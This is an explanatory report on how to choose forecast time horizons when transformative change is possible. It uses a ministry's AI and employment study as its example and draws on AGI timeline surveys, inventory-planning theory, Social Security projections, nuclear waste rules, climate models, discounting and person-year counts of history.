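# Choosing Forecast Time Horizons for Transformative Change

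## What a forecast horizon is

A forecast horizon is the furthest point in the future that a forecast covers. Business economists often forecast only a year or two ahead, while some forecasts of population, climate and technology run to 2100 or later. The choice of horizon matters most where large changes are possible, because a forecast that ends too early will miss them. If the horizon is too distant, the estimates for the last decades may be no better than guesses.

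Suppose that at the end of 2026 an employment ministry must decide whether its study of AI and jobs will end in 2030, 2050 or 2100. The country resembles the United States, where the labor force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast this rate. The median forecasts were 61.0% for 2030 and 58.3% for 2050. When the economists were asked to assume that AI systems would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the medians fell to 59.3% and 55.0%. Even in this fast case, a study ending in 2030 would report a drop of only about three percentage points, while one ending in 2050 would report a drop of nearly eight. The ministry's officials agree that they need "the right horizon", but they could mean four different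 things by it.

### Four meanings of the word

The plainest meaning of "forecast horizon" is the end date of the forecast, and the term is best kept for that. Forecasters choose this date when they decide what to publish, and anyone can publish a figure for 2100. The horizon differs from a forecast's range, which is the time between making the forecast and learning whether it was right. A study with a horizon of 2050 can contain forecasts with ranges of one, four and 24 years.

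Officials may instead be thinking of the planning horizon, the period over which a decision-maker considers a decision's consequences. Its length depends on the decision. A three-year retraining grant has most of its effects before 2030. A pension promise to a worker who is now 25 and will retire at 67 starts to cost money in 2068.

A statistician at the same meeting would probably mean the predictability horizon, the range at which a set of forecasts stops doing better than a stated baseline. It can be surprisingly short. In *How far can we forecast?*, Breitung and Knüppel (2018) tested the forecasts that Consensus Economics collects from professionals for the G7 countries and the euro area. Their baseline was each variable's long-run average, and they counted a forecast as uninformative once its typical squared error was as large as the variable's variance. Forecasters predicted growth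 up to six quarters ahead, but on average across countries their forecasts were informative for only two.

A forecast horizon depends on the baseline, so the baseline has to be stated. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a paper on air pollution, uses persistence, the assumption that the latest reading will continue. Its predictability horizon is the longest lead time at which a model still beats persistence, and a model that never does gets a horizon of zero. For the ministry, persistence would mean forecasting 62.6% for every future year. The horizon also depends on the variable being forecast. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work in which forecasts of quarter-on-quarter growth had a horizon of about one quarter, and forecasts of year-on-year growth about four. A forecast can also beat its baseline and still be too inaccurate for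 some users, such as a farmer who can be ruined by a 2°C error that may not trouble most people who check the weather.

The fourth meaning is the date at which someone expects an event, as in "AGI is on the horizon". The threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) varies by source. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. If such a system arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050.

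The economists gave a figure for 2050 because the survey asked for one. The ministry would be confusing two meanings of "horizon" if it took that figure as evidence that employment is predictable to 2050. In the fast case, the middle 80% of the economists' pooled probability ran from about 53% to 64% for 2030 and from about 45% to 65% for 2050, so the band widened from 11 points to 20. The bands reflect how unsure the economists felt rather than measured accuracy, and nobody can check the 2050 band for 24 years.

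Even if employment forecasts lose their value after a few years, the ministry still has to plan for the pension that falls due in 2068. Beyond those few years, it has to use wide intervals and long-run averages.

A third error is to end the study in 2050 because the median expert expects AGI in 2050. At least half of the probability of AGI's arrival then falls after the period studied, and most of the consequences do too, since they follow the arrival.

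The term "forecast horizon" has more than one meaning in the literature. In *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) use it for the period a forecast covers, and use "forecast limit" for the point where the forecast stops beating a reference. They note that ecologists had earlier used "forecast horizon" for the limit, so readers have to check which meaning a writer intends. More recently, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses "time horizon" for a different quantity that involves no future date: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model completes at a set success rate.

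### Transformative change

Some changes are so large that the questions an earlier forecast addressed may no longer apply. In this report, transformative change means change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, and transformative AI means AI that brings about such a change. The definition comes from Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Because the definition is based on effects, a system could qualify without matching every human ability, while a very able system that changed little would not.

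Readers kept underestimating how large a change "transformative AI" was meant to describe. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), Muehlhauser blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended size, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The shift after the first industrial revolution was far larger than any that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

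By that standard, the economists' fast case is not transformative. Their median forecast for 2050 in that case is growth of 3.5% a year, which is below the average of the postwar boom, and labor force participation of 55%, a level seen before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Yet in the same scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks. When AGI will arrive is therefore a separate question from when AI will be transformative, and the ministry should not use a date for one as a date for the other.

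### Probabilities and how to score them

A forecast of a yes-or-no event is most useful as a probability, because it can then be partly right. The forecast "participation will be below 62% in January 2030" can only be right or wrong. If the forecaster instead gives that outcome an 80% chance, readers can see how sure the forecaster is and, over many such forecasts, check whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

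The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For the 80% forecast:

- if participation is below 62%: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- if it is not: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The baseline called chance is the score from answering 50% to every question, which is 0.25 whatever happens. A more demanding baseline is the base rate, which is how often events of the given kind have happened in comparable cases. Suppose participation fell by a point or more in one out of five past five-year periods. Answering 20% every time will then score 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 if the pattern holds. Experts who score 0.20 on the same questions have done better than chance but worse than the base rate, so their predictability horizon has already passed if the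 base rate is the baseline, but has not been reached if chance is.

Base rates need comparable cases, and for transformative change there are perhaps two in all of history.

### Arrival distributions

An arrival distribution gives the probability that something will happen at each possible date, and the probability that it never will. A single date leaves out most of this information. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provided nearly everything needed to build such a distribution. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each of these three percentages by 0.8 gives the overall chance by that date, but only roughly, because the medians come from two separate questions.

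| Period | Overall probability | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 1.4% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 1.3% |
| 2066–2099 | 20% | 0.6% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 20% | – |

The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. Overall, that is around 2058. The published figure of 2050 is earlier because it leaves out the cases in which AGI does not arrive this century. The mode is the most likely date. At this coarse resolution it falls in the 2040s, where the probability per year is highest, so the most likely decade and the date with even odds are more than ten years apart in the same forecast. An 80% interval leaves out 10% at each end. Here it starts around 2033 and has no end date before 2100, because a fifth of the probability lies beyond that year. A forecast that gives "never" any probability has no average date.

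If the ministry's study period ends in 2030, it will probably end before AGI, as the panel defined it, arrives. The chance that the period includes AGI's arrival is about 40% if it ends in 2050 and about 80% if it ends in 2100.

### Growth and accumulating risk

A study's end date changes its conclusions even when its assumptions stay the same. One reason is exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by a fixed percentage each year. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage. Economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected 2.5% growth around 2050 in general and 3.5% in the fast case. At those rates, an economy doubles in 28 and 20 years, respectively.

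The second concerns events that may or may not happen in each year. If the chance is f a year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − f, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one event is what remains:

1 − (1 − f)^T

The standard example is the "100-year flood". As the US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, the name means a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any one year. Over a century, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding up the yearly chances works well over a few years but badly over many. Over a century it gives 100%, which is too high because some centuries have two or more such floods and 37% have none.

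The table applies both rules to the ministry's three end dates, with the economy of 2026 set to 1.

| End date | Years ahead | Economy at 2.5% growth | Economy at 3.5% growth | Chance of an event with 1% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 3.9% |
| 2050 | 24 | 1.81 | 2.28 | 21.4% |
| 2100 | 74 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 52.5% |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes an economy 4% larger by 2030, which is within the noise of an ordinary business cycle, but twice as large by 2100. Similarly, a risk that looks negligible in a four-year study can be more likely than not to occur by the end of the century.

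The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that the years are independent. If the chance varies, one multiplies the separate yearly figures. The simple version can still help check an arrival distribution. A constant 2.1% a year from 2026 gives a 24% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 56% by 2065 and 79% before 2100, all within four points of the panel's overall figures. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but a planner who wanted one number to summarize their view could use 2.1% a year.

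### Horizons in use

Published forecasts cluster on a few dates. The forecasting platform Metaculus, working with the data publisher Our World in Data, asked for predictions of 30 measures of human progress 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years after 2022. Karger and colleagues used 2030 and 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has answered questions about the end of 2026, 2040, the next 20 years and 2100. In its best-known forecast, Open Philanthropy looked 20 years ahead from 2016 and gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. There is also no agreed point at which a forecast becomes long-range. *Long-range forecasting*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, mentions ten years as one definition among others.

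Few of these dates come with an argument, though Metaculus chose its intervals because they were the ones that most interested its stakeholders. It offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year questions and another $8,000 on the three-year questions, but for 2032, 2052 and 2122 it paid only for good comments, $4,000 in all. Forecasters may behave differently when no one will soon check their answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and suggested that this was partly because the prospect of embarrassment fades at longer range.

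Another problem with round calendar dates is that they get closer. A forecast for 2030 made in 2020 covered ten years. One made at the end of 2026 covers only four, so a ministry that keeps the date out of habit has cut its horizon by more than half without deciding to. The ministry would find 2068 easier to defend than 2050, because that is when the 25-year-olds in its pension scheme retire.

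## Setting the horizon from the decision it serves

A horizon of 2068 suits the pension scheme because of its long-term commitments, but for a three-year retraining grant it would add nearly four decades of unnecessary forecasts. The ministry should therefore begin with its decisions. For each choice it has now, officials can write down how long the choice takes to have an effect, how long the effects last and how easily a later government could undo them.

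| Choice in 2026 | Effects begin | Effects end | Ease of reversal | Latest useful date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year retraining grant | 2027 | About 2030 | Easy, in any yearly budget | 2030 |
| New training college | 2030 | About 2070 | Partial, by selling the building | 2070 |
| Pension promise to a 25-year-old | 2068 | 2091, if the worker lives to 90 | Hard, because workers plan around it | 2091 |

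The last column is an upper limit. A forecast helps with a decision only if it could change that decision, and forecasts for the later years may not be able to. Suppose the college costs $120 million and brings benefits of $6 million a year from 2030. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in 2049. If officials are confident of demand until then, and could close the college afterwards at no cost, no forecast for the 2050s could give them a reason not to build it. The 2050s do matter if the ministry is choosing between this college and another whose benefits arrive later.

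A decision that can be reversed also needs a shorter forecast horizon. A ministry that could rewrite its pension promise every five years without harming anyone would need forecasts only up to the next rewrite. Ministries can rarely do this, because people in their sixties cannot go back and save more.

### When later data stop mattering

Operations researchers have worked out an exact version of this idea for factories. *Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model* (Wagner and Whitin, 1958) studies a firm that knows the demand for its product in each period and must meet it at the lowest cost. Each production run has a fixed setup cost, so making several periods' supply at once can save money, but units made early cost money to store.

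Suppose a setup costs $100 and storing one unit for one month costs $1. Customers want 50 units in month 1, then 40, 30, 50 and 130. The number of units that the workshop should make in month 1 depends on how far ahead the owner looks:

| Months of demand known | Cheapest plan | Total cost | Units made in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One run for month 1 | $100 | 50 |
| 2 | One run for months 1–2 | $140 | 90 |
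| 3 | One run for months 1–3 | $200 | 120 |
| 4 | Runs for months 1–2 and 3–4 | $290 | 90 |
| 5 | Runs for months 1–2, 3–4 and 5 | $390 | 90 |

Knowing demand for the first five months is enough to settle the answer. Storing month 5's 130 units for even one month would cost $130, which is more than a new setup, so the cheapest plan always has a new run in month 5. That run and later ones can supply everything from then on, so demand after month 5 doesn't affect the plan for the first four months. Four months of data would not have been enough, because if customers had wanted only 20 units in month 5, the owner would have done better to make 120 units in month 1, for a total of $320 against $330 for the best plan that starts with 90.

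Wagner (2004), in *Comments on "Dynamic Version of the Economic Lot Size Model"*, gives the rule in its simplest form. In a 50-period problem, if the cheapest plan for the first five periods alone includes a production run in period 5, the best decisions for periods 1 to 4 do not depend on demand in periods 6 to 50.

Bès and Sethi (1988), in *Concepts of Forecast and Decision Horizons*, built a general framework for such results that also covers uncertain futures. Sethi and Sorger restate its central definition in *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making*. A period T is a "forecast horizon" if the same first decision is optimal under all possible forecasts that agree with one another up to T, however long the problem lasts after T. This is narrower than the term's ordinary meaning, and "sufficient horizon" would be a clearer name.

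In factories, the sufficient horizon is often short. *Minimal Forecast Horizons and a New Planning Procedure* (Federgruen and Tzur, 1994) found in numerical tests that it usually spanned only a few orders, especially when costs or demand varied a lot. *Infinite Horizon Production Planning in Time-varying Systems* (Smith and Zhang, 1998) looked at firms whose unit costs do not fall with larger batches. For these firms, a forecast is long enough once it exceeds the longest time a unit could be worth storing. If making a unit always costs between $1 and $2, and storing it costs 5 cents a day, nobody gains by making it more than 20 days early, so 20 days of forecasts are enough.

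Forecasts also cost money. In a worked example by Sethi and Sorger, a firm buys forecasts one period at a time. It stops if it learns that demand in the first period will be three units, but if demand will be one unit, it buys a forecast of the second period and sometimes of the third. How far ahead to look therefore depends partly on what the nearest forecasts show.

Most firms use a simpler method, the rolling horizon. They plan for a fixed number of periods, carry out the first period's decisions, and plan again with newer data. A 1977 simulation study by Baker, which Sethi and Sorger review, found the method quite efficient in most cases.

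### Why large changes break the result

*Forecast, Solution, and Rolling Horizons in Operations Management Problems* (Chand, Hsu and Sethi, 2002) classifies more than 200 papers on such horizons. Most deal with inventory, production, capacity expansion, machine replacement and warehousing. The conditions that make a short forecast sufficient in these settings often don't hold for transformative change.

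In the workshop, stock falls to zero just before each new run, so the later months start afresh. But if a government lets a skilled profession die out, the loss carries over into every later period.

Suppose now that the workshop can make at most 100 units a month, rather than any quantity, and that customers will want 50 units in month 6 and 350 in month 7. Demand over the seven months is then 700 units, which the workshop can meet only by running at full capacity from the start. It has to make 100 units in month 1 rather than 90 because of an order six months away. Federgruen and Tzur note that no exact method was known for finding a sufficient horizon under capacity limits, even for a single product. Countries face similar limits when they train doctors or build power grids, so a need decades away can affect what they should do this year.

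Finally, the owner knows what setups and storage will cost. If a new technology cut storage costs to 10 cents a unit, the cheapest five-month plan would be to make all 300 units in month 1, and demand in month 6 would matter again. A transformative change could alter costs, the available options and even what the owner wants to achieve.

The planner then loses the proof but can still use a rough test. The planner picks a date, imagines the best and worst years that could plausibly follow it, and asks whether either would change today's choice. If neither would, the planner can end the forecast there. Otherwise, the planner needs to look further ahead or find an option that is easier to reverse. The test is weaker than the theorem because it covers only the futures the planner thought of.

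### Social Security and the length of a life

US Social Security pays retirement, survivor and disability benefits, mostly from current workers' payroll taxes. Its trustees project its finances 75 years ahead, although the law does not specify a period. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Long-Range Projections* (2021) explains that the trustees used to make projections "into perpetuity", assuming that costs would level off after 85 or 90 years. In 1965 an advisory council recommended 75 years instead, which was long enough to cover the lives of virtually everyone already in the system. The council saw no realistic basis for longer estimates, and added that the trustees' frequent revisions would leave time to adjust.

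In 2003 the trustees brought back an estimate with no end date, alongside the 75-year one. A technical panel wanted them to display it more prominently because it was part of the program's financial picture. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) objected that even the 75-year estimate was extremely uncertain. A forecaster in 1928 projecting to 2003 would probably have missed the Great Depression, the Second World War, the baby boom and the entry of women into the workforce.

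The actuaries also argued that assumptions that look harmless over decades become absurd when extended forever. If people keep living longer but never retire later, the typical worker eventually spends more years drawing benefits than paying in. They accepted infinite projections for one purpose, to show that a trend visible over 75 years would later reverse.

The gap between the two estimates is now large. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* estimates Social Security's shortfall with no end date at $71.9 trillion in present value, of which $42.6 trillion, or 59%, comes after 2100. The two shortfalls are closer as shares of taxable wages over the same periods, at 4.2% through 2100 and 5.7% with no end date.

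Whether news is good or bad can even depend on the end date. In 2026 the trustees lowered their assumptions about fertility and some kinds of immigration. The shortfall through 2100 grew because there would be fewer workers, but the infinite-horizon shortfall shrank in dollars because a smaller population would also draw fewer benefits later.

Congress can see that it has to act on Social Security without knowing what the program will cost in 2100. The Social Security Trustees expect the combined reserves to run out in 2034, and in 2048 even under their low-cost assumptions. Estimates for 2100 are very uncertain, with the retirement and survivors' program costing 11.76% of taxable wages under the low-cost assumptions and 29.85% under the high-cost ones. The longer projection matters mainly for deciding how large a remedy should be and whether it will last.

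The trustees count the program as sustainably solvent only if its reserves stay positive throughout the 75 years and are stable or rising relative to yearly costs at the end. The second condition helps them judge whether a remedy will last beyond the horizon without forecasting those later years. McClain and Thomas, whose simulations Sethi and Sorger also review, concluded similarly that in production planning, well-chosen conditions for the final period might be worth more than additional periods of data.

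### Yucca Mountain and the time of greatest danger

Yucca Mountain in Nevada is the proposed burial site for the most radioactive US waste. Waste containers can take many thousands of years to fail, so the greatest danger to people nearby may come very late. In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences recommended a limit on exposure at the time of peak risk. In its *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), the Environmental Protection Agency chose a 10,000-year period instead, because it already used that period for other long-lived waste and was concerned about the uncertainty of later estimates.

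Nevada and environmental groups sued. A 1992 law required the standard to be "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit (2004), a federal appeals court, ruled that the 10,000-year period was not. EPA points out that the judges did not find the standard unsafe. They also did not name a period of their own, according to Resilience's news report *Court Deals Blow to Effort to Bury Nuclear Waste in Nevada* (2004), though they quoted the Academy's view that a million years was possible.

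EPA's final rule (2008) therefore has two limits. For the first 10,000 years, the repository may expose a person nearby to no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year. After that, and up to one million years, the limit is 100 millirem a year. Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* described the rule as the first federal attempt to regulate public health so far ahead. It said the rule raised unprecedented regulatory issues and would likely face further lawsuits.

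A million-year forecast is conceivable only because it is mostly about rock, water and metal. Under EPA's rules, the site's assessors do not try to predict changes in society or technology. The employment ministry has to predict these changes because they are the subject of its forecast.

### Climate projections and the year 2100

Climate projections usually end in 2100, largely out of habit. Lyon, Saupe and colleagues explain in *Climate change research and action must look beyond 2100* (2021) that the year seemed suitably distant when researchers first used climate models in the 1980s and 1990s. It is now only about one human lifetime away. Few of the most complex models run past 2100, partly because longer runs take more computing time.

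Lyon and colleagues ran a climate model to 2500 to see what projections miss by stopping at the usual end date. The table compares their results for strong and weak climate policy, relative to the 2000–2019 average. The sea-level figures cover only the expansion of warming oceans, not melting ice.

| | 2100 | 2200 | 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, weak policy | 2.2°C | 3.6°C | 4.6°C |
| Sea-level rise, weak policy | 0.16 m | 0.37 m | 0.86 m |
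| Sea-level rise, strong policy | 0.09 m | 0.15 m | 0.24 m |

By this measure, strong policy prevents 7 centimeters of sea-level rise by 2100 and 62 centimeters by 2500. A government that looked only at sea level in 2100 would see almost no difference between the two policies.

Extending a forecast centuries past 2100 may change some decisions but not others. Forecasts to 2100 already support cutting emissions, since warming is about 1.7°C lower under strong policy, and a longer horizon only strengthens that case. But a city planning a new port might choose a different site after seeing the figures for 2200.

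The projections for farming are much less certain. Under weak policy, the land suitable for staple tropical crops shrinks by 2.3% (±6.1 percentage points) by 2100 and by 14.9% (±16.5 percentage points) by 2500. The model also leaves out new crops and farming technology, a serious omission over nearly 500 years. A planner could reasonably use the temperature and sea-level figures to 2500 and end the farming forecast much earlier.

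### How discounting shortens the horizon

Money that arrives later is worth less today, because money in hand can earn interest. Economists express this with a discount rate. At a yearly rate r, a benefit t years away has a present weight of 1 / (1 + r)^t:

| Years away | Weight at 1% | Weight at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% | 41% |
| 100 | 37% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 5.1% | 0.014% |

At a 3% discount rate, a benefit of $1 million in 300 years is worth about $141 today. At 1%, it is worth about $50,000, so a modest difference in the rate can determine whether the distant future affects a decision.

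The same weights show how much of the present value of a steady stream of benefits lies beyond a given date. If a project brings the same benefit every year forever, about 95% of its present value arrives within 100 years at a 3% rate. At 1%, that share takes 300 years. A planner who accepts covering 95% of the value could use these periods as effective horizons.

Benefits that grow over time offset discounting. In the Social Security trustees' figures, about half the present value of all future US output falls after 2100, which implies a discount rate less than one percentage point above the growth rate. Growth also helps explain why the length of the Social Security projection has become so important. When the trustees switched from a perpetual projection to a 75-year one in 1965, the estimated cost fell by only about 3%, according to the Congressional Research Service. At the time, they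 assumed no growth in wages or prices and discounted at the full interest rate.

Discounting can also lengthen the forecast a decision needs. Without discounting, the ministry's $120 million college pays for itself in 2049. If benefits are counted at the end of each year, that date moves to 2053 at a 1% discount rate and to 2066 at 3%. Later benefits count for less, so the college needs more years of them to cover its cost, and the ministry has to be confident of demand for longer.

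If distant forecasts are expensive enough, there is a limit to how far ahead it pays to look. Sethi and Sorger prove that a firm should never buy forecasts beyond the point where each further period costs more to forecast than (2 + r)/r times the largest possible operating cost of a single period. That multiple is 68 at a 3% rate and 201 at 1%. In practice, forecasts usually stop being worth their price much sooner.

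Government guidance on the discount rate differs between countries and has changed recently. In January 2025 an executive order directed the US Office of Management and Budget to reinstate the 2003 version of its guidance, Circular A-4, in place of a 2023 version with a 2% rate. The 2003 version calls for estimates at both 3% and 7%, and allows a further estimate at a lower rate when the effects reach future generations. At 7%, a benefit 100 years away counts for only 0.1% as much as the same benefit today.

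The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's Green Book sets a discount rate that starts at 3.5% and falls in steps to 1% for years beyond 300. Under that schedule, a benefit 300 years away weighs about ten times as much as it would at a constant 3%. Discount rates like these are mainly for comparing costs and benefits in money, and whether future people's welfare deserves less weight is a separate ethical question.

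### Too short and too long

A horizon is too short if a choice's main consequences come after it. If the ministry's pension study ended in 2050, it would show today's 25-year-olds paying contributions for 24 years and drawing no pension, so almost any promise to them would look affordable.

A horizon is too long if the extra years cannot change the choice. Extending the study of the retraining grant to 2100 would take up staff time without helping officials decide whether to offer the grant. The extra years can also mislead. The American Academy of Actuaries warned that the shortfall over an infinite horizon grows with interest every year even when everything goes as expected, so the public may think the program is getting worse. In the 2026 report, moving the starting date forward by one year alone added $1.9 trillion to the shortfall.

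The ministry can choose a different end date for each study. It can end its study of the grant in 2030 and extend the pension study to 2091, with a rough range for employment in the later decades. For the college, it needs to know whether demand will last until the building has paid for itself. If that depends on when transformative AI arrives, the ministry will have to plan for several possible arrival dates.

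## Measuring history and the future in years of human life

The ministry's planned college would stay in use until about 2070, so officials want to know how much could change by then. Calendar years may be a poor unit for estimating this from an equally long period in the past, because far more people now live, work and invent in each year. About 500 million people were alive in 1500, compared with 8.3 billion in 2026. The 44 years from 1500 contained roughly 22 billion person-years (a person-year is one year lived by one person). On UN projections, the 44 years from 2027 to 2070 will contain 417 billion.

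*The Economist* argued in 2011 that if people make history, then "two people make twice as much history as one" (quoted in the blog post *Humanity's recent surge*, 2011). Measured this way, the deep past is surprisingly close to the present.

### How to add up the past

The planner chooses a starting date, divides the time since then into periods, and multiplies the average population of each period by its length in years. The sum is the total number of years people have lived since the starting date. The planner then finds the future date by which people will have lived that many years again, or some other chosen number.

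The averages need care when population figures are thousands of years apart. The demographers behind PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* (PRB is the Population Reference Bureau) put the world's population at 5 million in 8000 BC and 300 million in AD 1. Halfway between these figures is 152.5 million, which over 8,000 years makes 1.22 trillion person-years. If the population grew at a steady rate, however, it was small for most of that time. The average is then

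(300 − 5) / ln(300 / 5) = 72 million

and the total is only 0.58 trillion. The same problem affects counts of births, which demographers can obtain by dividing person-years by life expectancy. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* used one set of data in both ways and got about 93 billion births with steady growth and more than 140 billion with simple averages.

### What the existing estimates show

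The best-known estimate of the total time humans have lived comes from "The Funnel of Human Experience", a 2018 post on Eukaryote Writes Blog. It combines population data from PRB and Our World in Data to estimate 1.65 trillion person-years since 50,000 BC. Half of those years came after 1309, and people alive in 2018 had lived 15% of the total.

Each year at today's population moves the midpoint forward by about ten years, because only about 400 million people were alive in the 14th century. The years 2019 to 2026 added about 64 billion person-years, which brings the total to 1.71 trillion and the midpoint to roughly the 1380s.

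*The Economist* started its count at AD 1 instead. Its chart, which Conversable Economist describes, showed that about 28% of the years lived since then fell in the 20th century and about 6% in the first ten years of the 21st. With later population figures, the 21st century's share reaches about 15% by the end of 2026.

Other researchers count births, and their estimates differ much more. PRB's total is 117 billion, while Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) estimates 66 billion, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. Most of the gap comes from assumptions about how long people lived. PRB assumed a life expectancy of about ten years for most of human history, which requires about 80 births a year per 1,000 people. Random Lives found no documented population that sustained such a low life expectancy, and used 24 years for farming societies.

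Person-years avoid most of this dispute because they depend on how many people were alive, and 24 years of life count the same whether they belonged to one person or two. PRB's count of births is 77% higher than the other, but its population figures imply only about 17% more person-years since 8000 BC. Counting births also gives an earlier midpoint than counting person-years, because people born recently live longer and so account for a larger share of years than of births. Random Lives puts the median birth at about 1121.

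A third approach is to count events. In the book chapter *How History Fades*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) analyzed five lists, published between 1876 and 2016, of major historical events. Shorter lists had earlier midpoints, so Taagepera and Nemčok adjusted the lists to a common length of 1,000 entries, which put the midpoint at around 1500.

The lists' midpoint near 1500 looks close to the midpoint in person-years partly by coincidence. If events simply followed population, the midpoint would depend on when someone wrote the list. Half of the person-years between 3000 BC and 1876 came before about AD 850. For a list that ends in 2016, the equivalent date is about 1460. A midpoint near 1500 is therefore too late for population alone to explain it in the older lists. Taagepera and Nemčok suggest that it also reflects historians recording less about distant times.

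### The forward calculation

The simplest version assumes that the population stays constant. If S is the past total and Y is the number of person-years added each year, the time T needed to match the past is

T = S / Y

With S at 1,710 billion and Y at 8.3 billion, T is 206 years. Matching only the 889 billion years lived since 1309 takes 107 years.

The population will probably keep growing for some decades, which shortens both times. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The yearly projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the UN's figures, add up to 725 billion person-years from 2027 to 2100. If the population then stays at its 2100 level, the person-years lived from 2027 on will equal those lived since 1309 after about 90 years, in 2116, and those lived since 50,000 BC after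 about 171 years, in 2198.

The starting date is partly a matter of choice. The next table uses Random Lives' population figures up to 1950 and the UN's figures after that.

| Start of count | Calendar years to end of 2026 | Person-years (billions) | Year when the future matches it | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 77 | 402 | 2069 | 43 |
| 1800 | 227 | 631 | 2091 | 65 |
| 1500 | 527 | 815 | 2109 | 83 |
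| AD 1 | 2,026 | 1,280 | 2155 | 129 |
| 10,000 BC | about 12,000 | 1,699 | 2196 | 170 |
| 200,000 years ago | 200,000 | about 1,790 | 2205 | 179 |

The date chosen for the start of humanity has little effect on the answer. Moving it from 10,000 BC to 200,000 years ago adds 188,000 calendar years to the past but only nine years to the answer. Starting at AD 1 instead of 1800 adds 64 years. A planner has to justify that choice on other grounds, such as whether the Roman Empire is relevant to the question.

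The midpoint is just as sensitive to the starting date. Half of the years lived since AD 1 came after about 1790, and half of those lived since 10,000 BC came after about 1430.

### Looking back as far as one looks forward

Forecasters have rules of thumb about how much history to study. Inayatullah (2012), in *Humanity 3000*, reviewed methods for forecasting 500 to 1,000 years ahead and recommended looking as far back as one looks forward. The technology forecaster Paul Saffo (2008), in *Embracing Uncertainty*, recommended going further: "Look back twice as far".

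Looking back twice as far as the forecast reaches allows for change speeding up. According to notes on an earlier talk, McGee's Musings' *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005), the change of the last ten years indicates what to expect in the next five. Suppose a quantity grows at a steady percentage rate, by a factor of x over the forecast period. Relative to its present size, it will increase by x − 1, and it increased by 1 − 1/x² over the past period twice as long. The two increases are equal when x is 1.618. That requires growth of about 10% a year over five years, which is plausible for a new technology, but only 0.65% a year over the 74 years to 2100. For anything that grows faster than that, the doubled look-back contains less change than lies ahead.

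Both rules usually refer to calendar years, but a planner can also apply them to person-years. The table shows where the study of history would have to start.

| Forecast ends | Equal, calendar years | Double, calendar years | Equal, person-years | Double, person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2003 | 1979 | 1996 | 1936 |
| 2070 | 1983 | 1939 | 1944 | about 1460 |
| 2100 | 1953 | 1879 | about 1670 | about 1050 BC |

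Under the equal rule, the choice of unit makes little difference for a forecast to 2050 but a great deal for one to 2100. For the 2100 forecast, counting in calendar years would have the ministry study the period since 1953, which includes no transformative change. Counting in person-years would start the period around 1670 and include the whole industrial revolution. Officials who plan to 2100 using only postwar history are assuming that the rest of the century will be no more eventful than the last 74 years.

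Counting in person-years also limits how far ahead the rules can apply. A forecast that ends after about 2113 covers more than half the person-years in history, so nobody can look back twice as far. A 1,000-year forecast of the kind Inayatullah reviewed would cover about six times as many person-years as all of history, if the population stayed near 10 billion. Inayatullah also warns that the writer's own values play a larger part in such forecasts as the span grows, so the probable future often turns into the preferred one.

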